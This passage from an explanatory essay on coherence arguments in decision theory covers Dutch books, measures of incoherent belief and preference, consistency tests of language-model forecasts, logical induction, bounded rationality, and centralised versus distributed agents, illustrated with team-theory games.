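A high score also doesn't mean that someone chose well. A subject who puts every token in the blue account has an index of 1, because her choices fit a utility function that counts only blue tokens. But when red tokens cost half as much, she could have had twice as many tokens with the same chance of being paid. Dziewulski and colleagues use a similar case to argue for a stricter test, which allows only utility functions that favour such improvements. *Ever since Ellsberg* describes a version of Afriat's index for this test, and another version that requires expected utility.

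### Degrees of incoherent belief

Measuring incoherent beliefs raises a different problem, because the loss depends on the size of the bets, which a bookmaker can choose. Mr B, who gave heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%, loses 30 cents when the stakes are $1 and $30 when they are $100. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of how language models handle probabilities, therefore records only whether a Dutch book exists, not how much the bookmaker would win.

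In the early 2000s Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed dividing the guaranteed loss by a measure of how much was at stake, which gives a rate of guaranteed loss. The rate depends on which measure we use. With $1 stakes, Mr B could lose at most $1.30 if we count each bet separately, so his rate is 23%. Ms A, who bets against him, could lose at most 70 cents, and dividing by that gives 43%. Dividing by the $2 total gives 15%.

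The philosopher Julia Staffel measures incoherence by how far someone's probabilities are from the nearest coherent ones. Mr B gives heads 60% and tails 70%, so the nearest coherent probabilities are 45% and 55%. Staffel argues that people who can't be perfectly coherent still benefit from getting closer, because on suitable measures they become harder to exploit and more accurate whatever happens. If Mr B adopts the coherent probabilities and the coin lands heads, his errors change from 0.4 and 0.7 to 0.55 each, and the sum of their squares falls from 0.65 to 0.605. If it lands tails, the sum falls from 0.45 to 0.405.

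Betting losses and distance from coherence can be the same number. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define a forecaster's incoherence as the profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. They prove that this profit always equals the largest change to any single probability in the smallest correction that makes the forecaster coherent. For example, each of Mr B's probabilities has to move by 15 points, and a trader can guarantee 15 cents per dollar staked.

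Forecasters can also contradict themselves over time, by giving odds now that differ from the odds they expect to give on average after seeing new evidence. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that if the largest such difference for any event is D, a trader can take at most D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's wealth as a sure profit, which is a fifth when D is 0.25. This limit doesn't measure whether either set of odds is accurate.

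### Language models as forecasters

Researchers can calculate these scores before the outcomes are known, which makes them attractive for testing AI forecasts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models about logically related events and treated the answers as prices in an automated market. A model's score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by correcting the prices. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite give a score of 0.010. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give a score of 0.057 because the same error counts for more near 0% or 100%.

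One study used ten kinds of consistency check and counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks that compared an event with its opposite.

Models that were more consistent also tended to be more accurate. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 for questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 for questions from news articles. The correlation reached 0.92 for one check on conditional probabilities, but it was −0.36 for the check on an event and its opposite on the news questions.

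A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected a model's answers to make them consistent. This improved results on the checks used for the corrections, but did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. Better models probably tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, but making a model consistent doesn't give it new information about the world.

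Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to forecast a stock's return for the next day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three ranges. In one case, a model gave 40% to one range and 38.33% to the next, but 81.67% to the two together, which is more than their sum of 78.33%. A trader who spread a dollar equally over three bets at these probabilities could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents.

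The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though the models ranked in mostly the same order on both measures. Coherence can't replace accuracy as a measure, because a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would be perfectly coherent.

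The score also depends on which questions are asked and how. Adding events can raise a forecaster's guaranteed loss but never lower it. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. It became almost perfectly coherent when it answered all 14 questions together. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. A model can therefore be coherent within one conversation but incoherent across several, where it can't compare its answers.

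### Language models' preferences

Researchers have also given language models the tests that economists designed for shoppers. In a 2023 experiment described in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and averaged over 0.997 on Afriat's index, higher than people averaged in similar experiments. But the small number of goods and budgets gave its choices few chances to form a circle. In a later experiment, telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert made its choices much less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results vary with the prompt and the version of the model, and that a prompt is only an analogue of a budget, so the experimenter may be wrong about what the options are, as with the coupons.

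In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a much wider range of choices. They took 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each option. They then fitted a utility to each state, with some random variation, and checked how well the utilities predicted the models' choices.

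Utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would give 25%, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The low rate is strong evidence that the preferences are ordered, but not that the model has good judgement, because a model that ranked the outcomes alphabetically would have no cycles.

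Mazeika and colleagues also treat more decisive answers as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. But the models had to answer "A" or "B", and a forced choice can hide a preferential gap.

We also need to know whether a model acts on its ranking outside the test. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

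Other language models judged the work without being shown what the sponsor had promised. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman instead told the models how important it was to do well, the resulting work won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect extra effort. The models ranked outcomes coherently, but in these tasks they didn't do better work for the outcomes they ranked higher.

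### When "incoherence" means variable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the word "incoherence" for something different. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Their measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

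variance / (bias² + variance).

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors are all scattered scores 1.

Variance in an agent's choices is different from incoherence in the economists' sense. A diner with circular preferences among pizzas who makes the same swaps every evening shows no variance, but a trader can still take their money. A shopper who tosses a coin between two baskets she likes equally varies from week to week without being incoherent.

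Hägele and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, variance accounted for a larger share of the errors in longer attempts, which were about as accurate as shorter ones. In the Qwen3 family, variance accounted for a smaller share of larger models' errors on easy questions and a larger share on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

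Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure supports only part of this, because it is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 5, and a larger model has 1 and 3. The share rises from 50% to 75%, although the larger model has less of both kinds of error. Hägele and colleagues also accept that bias could come to dominate if a model's training goal is badly specified, which they didn't think was a significant problem in their tasks.

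Averaging several answers reduces the variance. For o4-mini on the science questions, each doubling of the number of answers halved it. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo a step and try again.

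## What coherence costs, and whether agents are pushed towards it

Averaging many answers uses computing time, and so does every other way of making an agent more consistent. The coherence argument assumes that a sufficiently capable agent doesn't waste what it values. But an agent with limited time and memory has to use some of both to look for waste, and the search sometimes uses more resources than it saves.

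### Three genes and a doctor

Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A doctor thinks that a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three particular genes. Studies of patients find each gene in 60% of them. Each belief looks reasonable, but they can't all be true, because the average patient would have 1.8 of the genes and the doctor's hypothesis requires at least 2.

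A bookmaker can turn this into a sure profit. He buys a ticket from the doctor on each gene, for 60 cents each. If at least two genes are always present, every pair of genes includes one that is present, so he also sells her a $1 ticket on each of the three pairs. Each of these tickets pays $1 if the patient has at least one gene of that pair.

| Genes the patient has | Doctor's result on gene tickets | Doctor's result on pair tickets | Total |
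| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +$1.80 | −$3.00 | −$1.20 |
| 1 | +$0.80 | −$1.00 | −$0.20 |
| 2 | −$0.20 | $0 | −$0.20 |
| 3 | −$1.20 | $0 | −$1.20 |

Averaging exposed the contradiction only because the example is so regular. In general, we have to check whether any assignment of probabilities to the complete combinations (gene 1 present, gene 2 absent, and so on) would produce all the stated figures. Three genes have 8 combinations, but 300 genes have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability. By de Finetti's betting theorem, such an assignment exists exactly when the stated probabilities are safe from a Dutch book.

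When a set of probabilities is coherent, there is always a short proof that it is. In Finger's second example, one observer of an ant colony reports that at least 75% of the ants have mandibles or can carry leaves. Another reports that at most a third have mandibles or can't carry leaves, and a third reports that at most 15% have mandibles. All three can be right if 20% of the ants have neither trait, 5% have only mandibles, 70% can only carry leaves, and 5% have both. Anyone can check this list by adding up a few percentages, but finding such a list is harder.

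Probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for the whole class. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of probabilistic satisfiability, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. Whether one exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Probabilistic satisfiability becomes at least as hard, and probably harder, if the beliefs can involve products of probabilities, as they do when someone considers two events independent. According to *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025), it is then equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a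 solution in real numbers.

These results concern the worst cases, and many everyday collections of beliefs are easier to check. Coherence on its own can even take very little computation. A doctor who is certain that every patient has the first two genes and lacks the third can answer any question about combinations of genes without contradicting herself. Being coherent while also respecting the evidence takes much more computation.

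### Efficient compared with whom?

Probability theory also requires a coherent agent to be certain of every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit can sensibly give the claim a 10% chance, but doing so makes them incoherent.

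Anyone who has worked out the digit can take that person's money by buying tickets at 10 cents if it is a 7 and selling them if it isn't. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that to do this, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other party doesn't. To be safe from every possible bookmaker, an agent would have to know all of logic.

Yudkowsky claims that a very capable machine would look coherent to us, so efficiency in his sense depends on the observer. An agent is efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't find a better trade or plan than the agent's own. A grandmaster's chess is efficient relative to a beginner, but not relative to a good chess program.

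We can't use this relation to rank agents by efficiency. If two people have each worked out a digit of π that the other hasn't, each can take money from the other. A generally superior machine can therefore still lose money to an observer who has relevant information that it lacks. Recent language models have more information than most traders about most subjects, yet Andrews and Sarkar used only arithmetic to find guaranteed profits in forecasts that models gave in separate sessions.

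Yudkowsky's claim may still hold for many machines and observers. When it does, the observer should expect the machine to do at least as well as any plan the observer can think of.

### Prices that no quick trader can beat for ever

Garrabrant and colleagues turned this relation into a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. Each day the reasoner sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in mathematical statements, and a share is worth $1 if its statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover publishes proofs. Traders can buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, but each trader must be a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

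Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the prover takes ten days to prove it. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk and gains 50 cents a day forever after the proof, so this reasoner isn't a logical inductor. But a reasoner that makes the same mistake for a thousand days and then corrects it can be one, because the trader's profit stops growing.

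Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two statements is true but can never show which, and the reasoner prices them at 20 and 30 cents. A trader can buy one share in each for 50 cents in total, and the pair is worth at least $1.

To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a firm that combines all the permitted traders, gives each a budget, and puts less weight on those further down the list. Each day the reasoner examines the firm's strategy and picks prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the rules require orders to change continuously as prices change. If the firm buys a share at one price and sells it at another, it does neither at some price in between. If the whole firm can't make unlimited profits, none of its traders can.

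A logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each distant digit of π being a 7, as long as no quick program can predict the digits. It can also learn to trust a reliable source of conjectures long before those conjectures are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them. Each price eventually settles, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high for ever, and the final prices obey the laws of probability.

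But nobody can calculate a limit on how long a provable statement's price will take to approach $1. Such a limit would let us use the prices to decide whether any given statement has a proof, and logicians have shown that no program can do this. A logical inductor can therefore be incoherent on any given day and still satisfy the standard. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a reasoner will need for a particular task.

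### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Logical induction sets a standard for beliefs, and *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a similar one for decisions. In one of its examples, an agent chooses between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to a very remote binary digit of π. Standard decision theory requires the agent to work out the digit, which is almost certainly impossible in practice. An agent that can't predict the digit should take the 0.6.

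Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
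- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a new remote digit and a sure amount that varies. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that. This promise is always met, so from some point on the agent's estimate must be at least the sure amount. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. In tests it earns about 0.5, so the agent's estimate must also be at least 0.49, and the same argument works for any promise below a half. Because the estimates can't exceed the rewards on average, the agent must earn the sure amount or a half, whichever is larger. If it can't predict the digits,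 it can do this only by taking the sure amount when that is above a half and the digit when the sure amount is below a half.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but small allowances let them bid again occasionally. The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do. Under mild conditions, some extra time is unavoidable, because no agent can meet the standard for a class of programs that includes itself. Like a logical inductor, the agent is protected only against a specified class of simpler opponents.

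If one option always guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can identify that option quickly, then its average reward will be at least that much in the long run. So nobody can keep taking money from it at a steady rate forever. But the guarantee doesn't cover the first million decisions, and it treats each reward separately, so the agent may take a small reward now and lose a larger one later as a result. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their standard would also make the agent's beliefs coherent, as a logical inductor's are in the limit.

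Their theory also covers a case in which unlimited computing power wouldn't help. An agent chooses between half a point and a box. The box pays one point if the agent's program takes the half point, and nothing if it takes the box. An agent that knew it would take the half point would prefer the box, and one that knew it would take the box would prefer the half point, so no agent can both know what it will do and always choose the better option. A bounded rational inductive agent that faces this choice repeatedly learns to take the half point almost every time.

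Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use an older standard, which compares a program with others that could run on the same machine. By this standard, the best program may never check its own consistency, because the checks would leave too little time for everything else. A commenter on the online essay *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that never contradicts itself with one that is 1% faster but makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. In a race where a single mistake means losing, the faster agent wins if it makes none. Its chance of this is 50.5% over 68 steps and just under 50% over 69, so the careful agent is more likely to win only in races longer than 68 steps.

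### Reasons for an agent to reform

A capable agent will therefore tolerate some waste, but it may be pushed to reduce the rest. Grace (2021) describes three ways this could happen: the agent may reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may make it more coherent, or coherent rivals may outcompete it.

In one of Grace's examples, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something worse than the original $5 deal. Grace argues that what the assistant actually wants is what matters, even though an outsider could invent a utility function that fits these choices. If it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, but weighs the two differently in each deal, it has a reason to change.

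She guesses that reform would usually leave an agent with preferences close to its original ones. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. If she is right, reformed agents will mostly pursue ordinary goals with less waste, and won't become like the robot that twitches according to a table of random numbers.

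AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists what must be true for an agent to make itself coherent. The agent must be able to notice the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, and the prospect of that loss must motivate it to become coherent. The pressure towards coherence may often be too weak to matter. Grace observes that people still give inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though she adds that computers have learned some things much faster than evolution did.

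The condition about motivation is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose an agent values an apple at exactly $1 in some trades and exactly $2 in others. If it buys an apple for $2 and sells it for $1, it loses a dollar. It could conclude that it needs a single price for apples. But both trades were fair by its own valuations, so it could equally conclude that losing the dollar didn't matter. Grace herself says it isn't clear that a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards.

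People who notice that they are missing a dollar usually trust that judgement more than their judgement of each trade, so they change their prices. An agent with this habit has a reason to make its preferences consistent, but the habit must come from how the agent was built or brought up, not from the inconsistent preferences themselves.

### Selection, training and rivals

Outside pressure can push an agent towards coherence regardless of what the agent thinks of itself. *Agency and Coherence* imagines a population of creatures with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some creatures turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, so they end up where they started. Creatures that never undo their own work reach useful situations more often and leave more descendants. The pressure grows once coherent creatures are common, because they look for incoherent ones to exploit,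 whereas an environment without them contains traps only by accident.

The essay also quotes Yudkowsky's argument that training can make a system more consistent. Suppose a system trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Training that penalises the lost apple will adjust the parts of the system until they stop working against one another. Yudkowsky calls the resulting local consistency "an imperfect bounded shadow of a higher unbounded structure", and the structure he means is utility.

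But training corrects only the losses it measures. If the Monday and Tuesday trades belong to separate training episodes, each with its own score, the missing apple may not show up in either score. This may help explain why a language model can be coherent within one conversation and incoherent across several. *Agency and Coherence* also notes that most machine-learning systems train alone, without rivals trying to exploit them, so they face less pressure than the creatures in its imagined population.

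*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, another online essay, doubts that such pressure leads to a single fixed utility function. Evolution selected mammals for reproduction but gave them fear, play and friendship, which they value for their own sake and which influence them more in some situations than in others. The essay expects deep learning to produce similar sets of values, and calls for evidence that systems become more coherent with longer training or greater size. Mazeika and colleagues have since found that larger models are more coherent, although the rankings that Zhou and Ackerman fitted didn't affect how well models worked.

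Commenters on the essay replied that an agent may keep its values from interfering with one another without merging them into one utility function. One commenter added that agents with changeable values might leave themselves as they are and still build machines that maximise expected utility. The pressure towards coherence would then affect the machines they build.

### Avoiding exploitation cheaply

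In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximised expected utility. He concluded that the argument fails, but that the way it fails helps us see how to model such systems.

Agents have easier ways to limit their losses than becoming coherent. The diner with circular tastes in pizza could keep a list of every slice they have held and how much money they had when they held it, and refuse any swap that would return them to a slice on the list with less money. The diner would still pay a penny for pineapple and swap it for onion, but would refuse the final swap back to mushroom. Their tastes would still be circular, but nobody could take a second penny by leading them round the same circle.

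A clever exploiter could get round the list by making each slice slightly different, so that the diner never returned to exactly the same one. The diner would then need a broader rule, such as treating similar slices as the same, and a cleverer exploiter might get round that too. How much consistency the diner needs therefore depends on how clever the exploiter is.

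## Centralised, distributed and coalitional agents

The diner who keeps a list of past slices has one memory and makes every decision alone, whereas a company with branches in ten towns divides its information and decisions among its branch managers. One branch may sell a van for £5,000 on the same day that another buys an identical van for £6,000. The company has lost £1,000, much as Alice lost her apples, but neither manager has inconsistent preferences. Both want the company to make money, and neither knew about the other's trade.

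In 2019, Ngo looked for a non-trivial version of the coherence argument. He has since turned to agents made of subagents, which are parts with goals or decision rules of their own. According to his profile (*Richard Ngo*) from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he wants to understand how subagents combine into robust larger agents, and how the larger agents then change their subagents' values.

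### A dispatcher and her drivers

Ngo calls an agent centralised if its parts have little autonomy and act on one set of beliefs and goals. He thinks expected utility theory describes such agents. In a distributed agent, the parts decide for themselves and coordinate without a central authority. A taxi firm is centralised if a dispatcher tells every driver where to go, and distributed if the drivers look for passengers on their own and follow a few shared customs, such as leaving a passenger to whoever got there first. Autonomy comes in degrees, so most firms fall somewhere in between.

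Ngo thinks centralised agents are more efficient but less robust than distributed ones. A taxi dispatcher never sends two cars to the same passenger, but a rival who imitates her voice on the radio may send every car to the wrong place. Independent drivers sometimes race each other to the same corner, but no single fault can stop them all.

Ngo uses the term "coalitional agent" for an ideal agent that is as efficient as a centralised one and as robust as a distributed one. A comment on *Hierarchical agency*, an online essay about agents made of other agents, justifies the word on the grounds that coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, as an alliance divides into countries and then provinces.

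A centralised agent can have very specialised parts. *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026), an essay on whether one agent could match the advantages of many, argues that central control allows more specialisation because a part that never has to survive alone can lose all but one ability. The cells of an animal's body are an example.

### Robustness without a definition

An agent's efficiency can be defined exactly, for example as never choosing a dominated strategy. Ngo admits that robustness has no such definition yet. He says it is hard to formalise because a robust agent has to do well in situations that nobody predicted, including some that nobody could have predicted. He calls his own account of distributed agents tentative.

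To see the difficulty, suppose ten villages grow wheat, and every variety has a one-in-ten chance of blight each year. If all ten villages plant the same variety, they lose everything about once in ten years. If each plants a different variety and the blights strike independently, they lose just as much wheat on average, but the chance of losing everything in a given year is one in ten billion.

An expected-utility maximiser can value robustness against a danger she knows about. A planner who maximises the expected harvest will plant a single crop variety everywhere if it yields 1% more than the others, but one who considers a famine worse than ten poor harvests will plant a mix.

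She can't guard in the same way against a disease nobody has imagined, because it isn't on her list of possible states. If she adds a state for every conceivable disease, almost any planting plan is best for some set of probabilities, which is the same problem as with the man who digs up his lawn for treasure.

*Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* gives two reasons why many separate agents might cope better with surprises. The first is local knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that small firms know things about their own customers that a large firm can't collect or would average away. The second is exploration. Entrepreneurs try many ideas, and the few that succeed make up for the many that fail.

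The essay assumes that better technology will one day solve the problem of making parts cooperate, and tentatively concludes that a single agent could then supply these two benefits itself. For example, AlphaStar, a program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II, trained hundreds or more separate players against each other in a virtual league, but its designers created the whole league to serve one objective. A single agent could also avoid the waste of independent inventors trying the same idea, or one that others have already seen fail.

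The weak point of this plan is the judge that decides which experiments to stop, because a mistake in a single judge's standards would spoil every experiment. The essay therefore suggests using several judges with different standards, and deliberately trying some paths that the agent believes to be bad. Parts that can pursue a project against the whole agent's best judgement already have a good deal of autonomy, so an agent built this way would be partly distributed in Ngo's sense even though it had a single overall goal.

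### Information, control and goals

A group can be called "distributed" because its parts know different things (scattered information), make separate decisions (scattered control) or have different goals. Any one of these can occur without the others.

| Group | Information | Control | Goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifeboats without radios, searching for one survivor | Scattered | Scattered | Shared |
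| Branches that obey a head office but tell it little | Scattered | Central | Shared |
| Drivers who report everything to a dispatcher and all want the longest fares | Central | Central | Different |
| Three friends who vote on a pizza topping | Shared | Scattered | Different |

Scattered information and control can cause waste even when everyone wants the same thing, as happened with the vans. Groups whose members want different things, such as the friends, have extra problems.

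The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory in the 1950s, in drafts such as *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958). In a later encyclopedia entry, Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The theory is for working out which member should know and decide what, and then which rules the members should follow.

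A group of decision-makers can divide information and control in different ways. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) studies a team in which a central manager allocates resources among many processes, each with its own manager. In one arrangement, the central manager has full information, while the process managers make local decisions knowing only about their own process.

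### Two coins

Suppose Ann and Bob are in separate rooms and can't talk. Each sees the toss of a different fair coin, then shows a red or a blue card. They win if their cards differ when both coins land heads, and if their cards match in every other case. They both want to win, and they can agree beforehand on how each will choose a card.

If they both always show red, they lose only when both coins land heads, so they win three times in four. No other rules do better. To win every time, they would need all of the following:

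- Ann's card for heads matches Bob's card for tails.
- Bob's card for tails matches Ann's card for tails.
- Ann's card for tails matches Bob's card for heads.

But then Ann's card for heads matches Bob's card for heads, and they lose when both coins land heads. Any pair of rules therefore fails in at least one of the four equally likely cases. In *CHSH Game 1*, Irizarry-Gelpí checks the 75% limit with a short computer program. Each player has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs. Eight of these win three times in four, and the other eight win once in four.

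A further coin toss that both players can see doesn't help. They could use it to choose between two pairs of rules, but if each pair wins at most 75% of the time, so does any mixture of them. *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* (Brandenburger and La Mura, 2011) proves that signals don't help any team that can't face the same decision twice without realising it, provided the signals reveal nothing about the problem and obey classical physics.

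Quantum physics allows an exception in the two-coin task, which physicists call the CHSH game. IBM's *CHSH game* describes players too far apart for light to carry a message between them in time. If they share a pair of entangled particles, they can raise their chance of winning by about ten percentage points, according to *Lecture 14*, a set of notes on quantum information.

A centre that sees both coins and chooses both cards always wins. It has the same goal and cards as Ann and Bob, so the barrier between the rooms is the only reason they lose an average of one round in four. If each win pays £4, the team averages £3 a round and a centre averages £4, so a telephone line between the rooms is worth having only if it costs less than £1 a round.

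The team loses whenever both coins land heads, and no rules that Ann and Bob could follow would prevent this without giving up a gain elsewhere. An observer who ignores the barrier will think that the team is passing up a sure gain, since changing one card in that case only would have won. But Ann and Bob, like the visitor who missed the notice at the other door, lack the information they would need to make that change.

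A fair test of a team's efficiency must therefore compare its choices only with rules that its members could follow, given what each knows. This shouldn't excuse all waste. If the branch managers had telephones but never thought to call each other about the vans, they could have followed better rules. If they had no telephones, the company may still have been wrong not to buy them.

### When the centre fails

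The same game can illustrate the trade-off between efficiency and robustness. Suppose the centre breaks down in a fraction f of rounds and loses those rounds. It then wins 1 − f of the time, so the team in separate rooms does better if f is more than a quarter. These numbers are chosen for convenience. Real centres may fail much less often, and the example assumes that Ann and Bob never fail.

The result also depends on what Ann and Bob do when the centre breaks down. If they show red whenever they hear nothing from it, they still win three-quarters of the rounds with a breakdown. With breakdowns in 40% of rounds, they win 90% of the time overall instead of 60%. With this fallback, a centre that fails only by going silent never leaves the team worse off than having no centre.

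This backup doesn't work if somebody takes over the centre and sends false orders, because Ann and Bob have no reason to ignore them. Ngo warns of this kind of failure when he says that a group with a leader is vulnerable to anyone who can impersonate or corrupt the leader.

We could calculate the better arrangement in both cases because we knew how often the centre failed. Ngo's robustness is also supposed to cover failures that nobody has listed, and the example can't show how to measure robustness to those.

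### Two cooks and a frittata

Team theory also applies to a single agent with limited memory, because such an agent is mathematically equivalent to a team that can't communicate. Brandenburger and La Mura explain this equivalence, which Marschak and Radner had noted in 1972. For example, Ann and Bob could be the same woman on Monday and Tuesday, if on Tuesday she remembers her rules but has forgotten how Monday's coin landed.

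In an example from Brandenburger and La Mura, two distracted cooks have to turn a frittata once and then serve it, but neither can tell whether the other has already been to the pan. The team scores 4 if one cook turns it and the other serves it, 1 if both turn it, and 0 if the first cook serves it without turning it.

Since the cooks can't tell who is first, any fixed rule makes them both do the same thing. They score 1 if they always turn the frittata and 0 if they always serve it. Now suppose each cook turns it with probability p, using a separate random device. Their average score is

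4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is two-thirds.

| How each cook decides | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Always serve | 0 |
| Always turn | 1 |
| One shared coin toss tells both cooks what to do | At most 1 |
| Separate devices, each with a two-thirds chance of "turn" | 1⅓ |
| Two coins that always land opposite ways | 2 |
| Each cook can see what the other has done | 4 |

An expected-utility maximiser with a good memory never does better by tossing a coin than by taking its best option. These cooks don't violate the independence axiom when they randomise, though an observer might conclude that they prefer a gamble to each of its prizes, which the axiom forbids. Using separate randomising devices means they sometimes turn the frittata once and then serve it, which they could never do with a fixed rule.

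### Copies of one agent

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Ngo how he would classify a group of fully autonomous agents that have no hierarchy but share the same values. Dai thinks such groups are likely to appear, because their members have no reason to lie to one another and so can coordinate easily. The members might all be copies of one successful agent, or agents that started with different values and agreed to adopt a compromise.

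He guessed that Ngo would call such a group centralised, and thought this would be misleading. It would group the copies with people who obey a central authority but who, unlike the copies, have a hierarchy and different values.

Ngo answered that members of a group can share values without trusting each other, as when citizens all hate a dictator but can't act together to remove him. He calls a group centralised if it solves this problem by appointing a leader, and distributed if it solves it because its members all value honesty, so everyone can find out what the others really think.

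Ngo distinguishes terminal values, which concern what to achieve, from procedural values (or ethics), such as honesty, which concern how to act. He thinks shared terminal values help a group become a coalitional agent but are far from enough. In some honour cultures, for example, people share values that make unfamiliar kinds of cooperation look like weakness.

Dai replied that the citizens don't share values in his sense, because each would prefer the others to take the risks. He meant agents with the same utility function over the state or history of the world and the same starting beliefs. Ngo accepted that the dictatorship was only the closest real example, but argued that even selfless citizens could remain stuck.

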